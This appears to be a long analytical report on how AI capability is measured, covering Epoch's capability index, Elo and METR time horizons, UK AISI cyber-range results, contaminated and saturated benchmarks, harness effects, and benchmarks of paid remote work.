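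Scores near the top of a benchmark are especially uninformative. If Z scored 97% on the easier benchmark instead of 95%, its implied capability would rise by more than 5 points, whereas going from 62% to 64% on the harder one would raise it by less than 1. A toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a similar result with real data. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier, implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

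### The Bayesian version and the trend

Until November 2026, Epoch published the best-fitting capability estimate for each model and estimated its uncertainty by refitting the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. It then switched to a Bayesian model, saying this gave better-justified uncertainty estimates and allowed direct comparisons between models.

The Bayesian version keeps the logistic formula but produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, with more plausible sets appearing more often. A model's ECI is now its average capability across these sets, and its 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes that the noise shrinks as the expected score nears 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they are assumed to scatter by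 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%.

Since each set includes every model, an analyst can count the sets in which one model scores higher than another, which is useful at the top of the index, where the gaps are small. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an ECI of 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Those ranges don't establish which model was better. They also don't show that the two were equal, because some errors affect both models together. The reference models have no range because Epoch sets their scores by definition.

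The trend of 14 points a year comes from the same September data, before the Bayesian change. It is a straight line through the scores of 13 reasoning models, each the best available when it came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The slower trend, 6 points a year, is based on ten earlier models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If the faster trend continues, a new frontier model released on 1 January 2027 would score about 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. The index starts in 2023 because Epoch has too few results for older models to estimate their scores reliably.

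A model's score also depends on the settings it runs with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the mock AIME without extended thinking and 78% with it. In the older edition of the index, which listed these settings separately, extended thinking raised its ECI from 138.1 to 142.5. That is nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so a comparison between two developers can mislead if one model ran at full effort and the other did not.

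### The Artificial Analysis index and Elo ratings

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on a set of benchmarks. The calculation is easy to follow, and a model's score does not change because another model took a new test. But Artificial Analysis has to choose the weights and replace benchmarks once the best models saturate them, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. The company has also estimated some models' results instead of measuring them, without clearly labelling all of them in its data feed, which makes long trend lines less reliable.

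An average and a logistic fit can give different sizes for the same improvement. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark, and another improves from 85% to 95% on an equally weighted one. The average rises by the same amount in both cases. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the ECI formula implies a gain of 4 points for the first model and 12 for the second. The results differ because every percentage point counts equally in the average, while points near 0% and 100% count for more in the logistic formula, which assumes they are harder to gain.

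Elo ratings, which Arena derives from users' votes, come from contests between models. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A model with an Elo rating 100 points above its opponent's wins about 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points raises this to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. Elo uses the ECI formula, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty and the same slope for every contest. A gain of 100 points multiplies a model's odds of winning by about 1.8 against any opponent, so equal differences in Elo have a consistent meaning.

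A gap in Elo ratings predicts only how often people will prefer one model's answers to another's. People may prefer an answer because it is friendlier or better formatted, and they often cannot check a difficult one. A model that wins 91% of votes against another is about ten times as likely to win a vote as to lose it, but it is not necessarily ten times better at mathematics or programming. Elo ratings suit questions about which model users will like. The ECI excludes Elo-style benchmarks because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

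### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, uses human working time as its unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt them. It then fits a curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and an α of 0.8 would complete a 16-hour task about a quarter of the time. Its chance of success would reach 80% only for tasks of about 42 minutes or less.

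The unit is easy to understand but depends on whom METR times. On tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the outside programmers who provided some of its timings. If the engineers' times were the standard, the same model would have a horizon about a tenth as long on the same tasks.

Using a single slope for both short and long tasks also means that better performance can lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some of the shortest tasks. If it had succeeded at them, its estimated horizon would be about 25% shorter, because the fitted curve would become steeper to match the perfect record on short tasks and would reach 50% success at a shorter task length.

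METR's task suite now has too few tasks that the best models fail. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the tasks METR has timed, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by August 2026 Epoch AI had described the measure as saturated. Extending it would require longer tasks, and people would have to spend days or weeks on each one for METR to time it.

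Epoch can add harder benchmarks to the ECI more easily, since it only has to include them in the fit, but someone still has to create them. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has its own version of the index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made its score more uncertain.

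### Why scores rise together, and where one number fails

A single index is useful only if scores on different benchmarks move together, and they do. This could be because a general ability connects them or because companies improve many domains at once. In the second case, a high index score would be a poor predictor of performance in a domain where the company had not invested.

Some evidence suggests that ability does carry over from one kind of task to another. Epoch AI found that models improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers probably did not train them on. Models also did nearly as well at rebuilding large programs in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch suggests that the length of text over which a model can reason coherently may account for much of its score on the index, which would explain why scores rise in many domains at once. Mathematical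 puzzles and code are easy to check, though, so these results may not extend to work where a good answer is harder to recognise.

The index also predicts results outside its own data. The Rosetta Stone paper used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon and reached an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores, and a high R² is easy to get by chance with so few.

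The specialisation of Claude models also appears in the index's prediction errors. They scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Small models can be even further from the prediction. In Epoch's older data, Alibaba's 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder had an ECI of only 85 but scored 35% on GSM8K, while Falcon-40B had an ECI of 104 and scored 25%.

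A single score fails most when it is used to compare people with models. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles easily but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single ranking of people and models can match the results on both tests.

An August 2026 version of the index gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. These roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The formula also accounts for the score a test-taker would get by guessing. This version includes nine levels of human skill, from an average person to a committee of experts.

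Models were above every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, the best models were probably above the average person but below experts. On long practical tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. The four-ability version predicted results left out of the fit far better than a one-ability version.

The scientific result needs careful interpretation because broad recall raises benchmark scores. The best model scored 81% on one set of chemistry questions, compared with 43% for people with doctorates in the right field. The model was better at answering these questions, but that does not show that it is better at doing chemistry.

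The four-ability version also depends heavily on assumptions. Only about 6% of the possible scores existed, and without added assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The analysts therefore required experts to be at least as good as non-experts at everything, and gave newer models a mild expected advantage over older ones in the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The claim that human and machine abilities have different profiles is well supported, but the exact point at which a model passes a given human level is much less certain.

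### A straight line or an exponential?

The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. The two charts may show the same kind of progress on different vertical axes.

Test scores can be used to rank models much more reliably than to measure the distances between them. If an analyst replaces every capability C with 2^(C/5) and redraws each benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score stays the same, because each new number corresponds to exactly one old number. The scores therefore can't be used to determine which scale is right. Epoch gets definite distances by assuming that all benchmarks follow logistic curves that differ only in difficulty and slope, which is only approximately true of real benchmarks.

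On the new scale, a gain of 14 ECI points a year becomes a sevenfold increase each year, with a doubling about every four months. This looks much like METR's chart because METR's formula is the ECI formula with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. METR publishes h, while Epoch publishes the equivalent of ln h. In the equation fitted in the Rosetta Stone study, the time horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch's rule of thumb of 5.

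The choice between the two charts depends on how capability should be measured. If each extra minute of time horizon adds the same amount of capability, recent progress looks implausibly large. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so a single update would represent more progress than everything in AI before it. Evidence from people also favours a logarithmic scale, because their times on a task tend to differ by multiples. A child may take twenty times as long as an adult to multiply two numbers, but that doesn't make the adult twenty times as intelligent.

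The exponential scale might better reflect economic value, because employers pay for work by the hour, and a model that can do tasks twice as long may be able to take over much more work. But the length of the tasks in METR's suite doesn't measure how much of that work a firm can hand over.

The choice of scale also affects evidence that AI progress has sped up. The apparent acceleration in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, but also with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, the new benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. In principle the ECI formula adjusts for this, but only if the logistic curve fits old and new benchmarks equally well. If it does not, or if the new benchmarks favour the skills that reasoning models are best at, part of the jump from 6 to 14 points a year could come from the change in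 benchmarks rather than from faster progress.

METR's suite has a similar problem. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly short software actions, and the rest are mostly longer. The time horizon began rising faster at about the point where models moved from the first group to the second. The ECI and METR's results therefore provide less independent confirmation of an acceleration than they seem to. Among other measures, a set of mathematics benchmarks showed an acceleration, but WeirdML did not.

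Epoch AI's *FAQ* defends the ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere, but accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The claim holds within the ECI's statistical model, where a 10-point gain always multiplies an AI model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. It is weaker for ability in general, because nobody has an independent measure of how impressive a gain is. Another defence is that the overall trend does not depend much on the exact formula, since ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order. But any fairly evenly spaced scores would correlate highly with their own ranks, so this does not show that the distances between scores are correct.

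Several uses of the index remain valid even if its scale is stretched. It can rank models that took different tests. It can give the expected score on a familiar benchmark; for example, a model at 150 on the current scale should get about 72% on ARC-AGI. It can also show when one developer reached a level that another had reached earlier. Stretching the scale does not change those dates, so a lag in months is a safer comparison than a gap in points.

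Detecting an acceleration is possible but requires more caution. In simulations, the Rosetta Stone method could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting one line to its index before a chosen model and another after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. A ratio above 1 suggests faster progress, but it could also result from a change in the tests. Repeating the calculation with a fixed set of benchmarks would help tell these explanations apart, as long as scores on those benchmarks can still rise.

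## Measuring performance in a single domain

Some decisions depend on a single ability. A government that worries about AI-run attacks on company networks needs to know whether a model can carry one out. An average score across mathematics, coding and science is only indirect evidence. A test in that domain gives more direct evidence, but its designer makes several choices that can each change the score a great deal.

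### Designing the test

The evaluator starts by choosing a domain and the level of performance that would change someone's decision. In hacking, success against a small, poorly defended network is weak evidence of success against a well-defended one, so the evaluator has to decide which kind of network matters before building the test.

Short tasks that each check one skill are easy to build and score. Long exercises are closer to the real activity, but an evaluator can run only a few. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses both. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's suite of 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty. In a typical one, called a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a computer can check whether it succeeded.

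Evaluators must next choose how much compute each model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far higher token limits than usual. Evaluators typically allow about 64,000 tokens for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and about 1 million for a FrontierMath problem, but the researchers allowed 5 million and 10 million. Scores on both benchmarks kept improving well past the usual limits, and newer models usually did better at high limits, so a low fixed limit can hide progress. The researchers recommend publishing the score as a curve against compute. The top of the curve indicates what a well-funded actor could do, and the bottom indicates what almost anyone could. Epoch AI notes that the gains tend to be logarithmic at best, so each tenfold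 increase in tokens adds about the same amount to the score. But an ability that costs too much today may become affordable as prices fall.

McFadyen and colleagues also ran their main benchmarks with and without feedback on whether each answer was right, and let models submit up to 999 times. Which condition is more realistic depends on the domain. An attacker finds out immediately whether a password worked, but a doctor making a diagnosis isn't told whether it is correct. On questions with short answers, feedback and unlimited guesses can let a model find the right answer by trial and error without knowing it.

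A human baseline gives the score a meaning outside the test. To establish one, the evaluator can time skilled people or record how many tasks they complete. The baseline should include the hardest tasks, even though they are the most expensive to time.

The evaluator also has to fix the required reliability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that the company released in September 2026, includes results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If its failures had been random, four attempts would have solved

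1 − (1 − 0.559)^4 ≈ 96%

The model must therefore have failed many of the same tasks on every attempt. Retrying corrects occasional mistakes but does not help when the model lacks the ability to do the task. The four-attempt score is useful to someone who can easily retry and recognise success, but the single-attempt score matters more where one failure does damage.

Finally, the evaluator should report failures and where they happened. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, an exercise built around industrial control systems, the model did not finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Pass rates also miss some failures. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a research paper that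 Claude Fable 5.2 wrote in November 2026, which had a clever research design but ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

### AISI's simulated network attacks

The Last Ones is a 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it, and gives each model up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI later added Zero Energy, an exercise with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route through the network. These are the results for successive models in 2026:

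| Model | Exercise | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
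| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ less than their results in the table. Digital Watch reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, and a later AISI post reported 3 in 10.

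The share of runs a model completes can also rise abruptly while the model improves gradually. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish 3% of its runs. At 95% it would finish 19%, and at 99% it would finish 72%. Real steps are not independent, since a model can retry or find another route, but small gains in reliability still compound over a long chain. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

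AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the exercise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one other run short. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

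The test conditions limit what the result implies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and that nobody was defending the simulated network. An error in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The exercise therefore tested what a model can do from inside a network, and AISI plans a version with separate starting positions inside and outside. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still calls the results a floor, because better software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. That is reasonable for a model that starts inside an undefended network, but the results don't support the same conclusion for a model that has to break in.

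Both Astra models completed everything in Zero Energy, so completion rate can't rank them, but they differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of its median.

### The trend in cyber ability

AISI uses its short tasks to estimate a time horizon like METR's, requiring 80% reliability and limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

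In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 a year and the second by almost 6. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so no one model accounts for the trend. But the estimate changed a lot in three months, and AISI had few models to fit.

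Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, but AISI could not measure by how much. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit allows comparisons between models but understates what each can do.

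Saturation appears before every score reaches 100%, as the upper end of the uncertainty range extends further up and the few remaining failures start to decide the ranking. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Evaluators who see these signs need harder tasks. Until those are ready, they can compare models by cost and time.

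### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its corrected problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best model at launch scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

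The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors can't explain the rise. If 42% of the original 50 problems had been impossible to score correctly, 29 sound ones would have remained, and the best model, which had solved two or three problems, would have scored at most about 10% on them.

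Errors distort high scores much more than low ones. On the same assumption, a model that solved every sound problem would have scored 58%, and an analyst might have concluded that progress had stalled. Flawed tasks tend to show up as a ceiling that models from different companies reach together. Another sign is that strong models independently agree on an answer that differs from the official one. Evaluators can look for such errors among the problems that every strong model fails. They should also check some successes, because a task that accepts wrong answers raises scores without producing suspicious failures.

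Models were soon solving most of the corrected set too. When Astra came out, OpenAI listed four other models with scores between 73% and 88%. Each problem is worth more than 2 percentage points, so a score of 97.6% leaves about one unsolved. Epoch AI now also tests models on mathematical problems that nobody has solved, so developers have no existing answers to train on. But a model's failure on one of these problems is hard to interpret, because mathematicians have failed to solve it too.

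### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how efficiently it acts compared with a human baseline. The model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the current state, stores what happened earlier and carries out its chosen actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long record of past steps.

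The 37-point difference between harnesses is larger than the gap between Astra's standard score and the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July. OpenAI's announcement lists 99.9% next to 30.2%. In a footnote, OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, but 99.9% is more relevant to a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's software. Even a common harness is not perfectly neutral, because a developer may have trained its model to work with a different one. Running the same model in at least two harnesses shows how much the harness affects the score. If the score changes a lot, it measures the model and its software together.

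### Training towards the test

A high score can also come from familiarity with the test. ExploitBench measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but those flaws may have been in the models' training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

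Familiarity may explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Timing experts on both sets would help separate these explanations, as would testing a model whose training ended before anyone had published the flaws in either set. Astra stayed ahead on the new set, and its lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, partly because the 100% maximum limited its lead on the original test. An analyst who used only the original test would have overestimated both models' ability to exploit new flaws and underestimated the difference between them.

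Developers may also deliberately optimize models for benchmarks, a practice called "benchmaxxing". Signs of this include a model scoring much higher on a well-known benchmark than on an obscure one for the same skill, or scoring lower after an evaluator rewords the questions.

### From answering questions to laboratory work

Evaluators often test knowledge because practical skill is expensive to measure. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology on AISI's question sets, and models have far surpassed them in biology. High scores do not establish laboratory skill, so AISI also tests whether models can plan and troubleshoot experiments, where it has seen considerable progress. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that some barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists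 are eroding.

A randomised trial can measure more directly whether AI helps people do the work. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model, then compare how many succeed in a real laboratory. The only known trial of this kind with novices used models from mid-2025 and found no significant difference on its main outcome.

That result is evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Suppose each group has 100 people and 6 succeed without AI. Even if AI doubled that number to 12, the difference would not be significant in a standard statistical test. Trials of difficult work often have this problem because few people in either group finish. Measuring partial outcomes, such as the number of stages completed, makes an effect easier to detect, though organisers should choose these measures before seeing the results.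 The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so the trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Checking whether a domain follows general capability

An analyst can test whether AI is improving faster in one domain than in general by comparing growth in that domain with growth in a general index such as the ECI. The ECI's recent growth is equivalent to METR's software time horizon doubling about every 4 months. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, so until then cyber ability was growing at roughly the same rate as general capability. It may have grown faster since, because later models exceeded AISI's trend, but AISI's tasks were too short to measure by how much.

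Analysts can check a single model by comparing its actual score with the score the index predicts. They should first refit the index without any benchmarks from that domain, so that the domain's own results don't influence the prediction. Suppose the index predicts 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and the model scores 73%. The difference is 1 in log-odds, or 10 ECI points, which is about eight and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. One such result could be due to noise or the model's familiarity with the test. Similar results on several of the domain's benchmarks are much better evidence that the model is ahead in that domain.

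OpenAI's last two major models show how uneven an improvement can be:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The general index barely moved from Sol to Astra, but Astra was far better at mathematics, scientific computing and hacking, and it completed Zero Energy, which Sol never did. The index itself may partly explain this gap. Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points on version 4.1.1 of the index, but the two models tied for first place on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced days after Astra's release. Progress in a domain can appear faster than general progress because the general index no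 longer registers improvement, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with a second index.

### When a specialised system beats a general one

A specialised system has the advantage when the task is narrow and stable and a large model can't be used. For example, small models run on Ukrainian military hardware that could not fit a general model, whatever its benchmark scores. When a task combines many skills or changes along the way, general models have the advantage. Help Net Security describes both Astra models as general-purpose, and they solved Zero Energy by combining protocol analysis, knowledge of operating systems and cryptography.

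To compare a general model fairly with a specialised system, an evaluator should give both the same tasks, money, time and hardware. The general model should run in a suitable software harness, which can provide some of the benefits of specialisation without new training. The evaluator should then add tasks slightly outside the specialised system's usual range. If the system's score falls sharply on these, it is the better choice only as long as the task stays the same.

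## Checking test scores against paid work

A computer can check whether a model broke into a simulated network or solved a mathematics problem, but paid work has to satisfy a client or employer, who may reject a result that is mostly right. To find out whether high scores translate into useful work, assessors give models jobs that people do for pay and judge the results by the same standard. They also measure how much more people produce with AI.

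### Choosing the tasks

One approach is to use jobs that clients have already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, does this with 240 projects. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and excluded work that needs physical labour, contact with other people or a long wait to see whether it succeeded. Most of the projects came from freelancers, who supplied the brief, the input files and the work they had delivered.

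The median project cost was $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours, but a few much larger projects raise the averages to $633 and 28.9 hours. One project was to make a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement. The index has a lot of multimedia work because evaluators had to be able to judge each result on a screen or by ear, as Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) points out.

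Another approach is to choose tasks by their share of the economy. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) consider this a mistake. They argue that the best models are already not worth their price for many tasks, so a test that tracks those models should cover the work where they matter most. Their benchmark, SemiAnalysis's GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven domains, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. It leaves out government and real estate.

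The choice of tasks can change how far apart two models appear. Suppose an expensive model completes 60% of administrative tasks and 30% of chip-design tasks, while a cheap one completes 58% and 5%. If administration gets 95% of the weight because it is a larger part of the economy, the models score 58.5% and 55.4%. On chip design alone, they are 25 points apart. Weighting tasks by their share of the economy is useful for estimating how much existing work AI could do. A test like GDPx is better for comparing leading developers, although its designers had to guess where the best models will be worth their price.

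Epoch AI used its own staff's work for its Automation Reports. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of employees. That standard is realistic, but Epoch is a research organisation, and its tasks may not resemble those of other employers.

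| Test | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| RLI | Projects a reasonable client would accept | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| Epoch's Automation Reports | Grading criteria met | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| GDPx | Score across all tasks, with all-or-nothing grading in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| GDPval | Tasks on which experts rated the AI's work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |

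### Judging the results

The same model can get very different scores on these tests. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. It ran with more reasoning effort on GDPval, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average and usually produce an office document. RLI projects take four times as long and often require a video or a 3D model, which current models are worse at producing than documents.

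RLI judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Three people now judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4% agreement between judges. But when almost every project fails, judges would often agree by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

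Judging by hand is slow and expensive, so the benchmark's developers also built an automated judge. They tuned it on older models until it accepted about as many projects as people did. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the automated judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it can help compare models but not estimate how much work they can do.

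Epoch gives partial credit, so a score of 65% does not mean a model can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or revised each of these results if an employee had submitted it. Small failures compound, as they do across the steps of a simulated network attack. A model that met each of ten criteria 65% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

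### How the results have changed

When the RLI launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects. The 95% confidence interval for that score is roughly 12% to 21%, so chance does not explain the rise. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, but that five-project difference is too small to show which is better.

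Some of the rise could come from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows 24 hours, provides more than 30 professional applications, and uses a second agent to criticise the work until it finds no more problems or the budget runs out. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The difference in budgets complicates the comparison with Opus 4.8, but most projects didn't reach the limits. Rerunning a 2025 model under the new conditions would show how much of the overall rise comes from them.

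A general index would not have predicted Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 on paid work. Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, but it completed two and a half times as many RLI projects as GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because the two results are for different versions of GPT-5.5.

The RLI results also suggest that METR's time horizon does not apply to all kinds of work. METR assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. On the RLI, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can complete a 16-hour freelance project.

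In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the ECI, and found that none met its employee standard. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it "sets a new quality bar for AI in complex professional work". Both claims can be true because OpenAI was comparing Astra with other AI models, while Epoch was comparing it with employees.

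The comparison between AI models also has problems. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the result used partial credit, and Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113.

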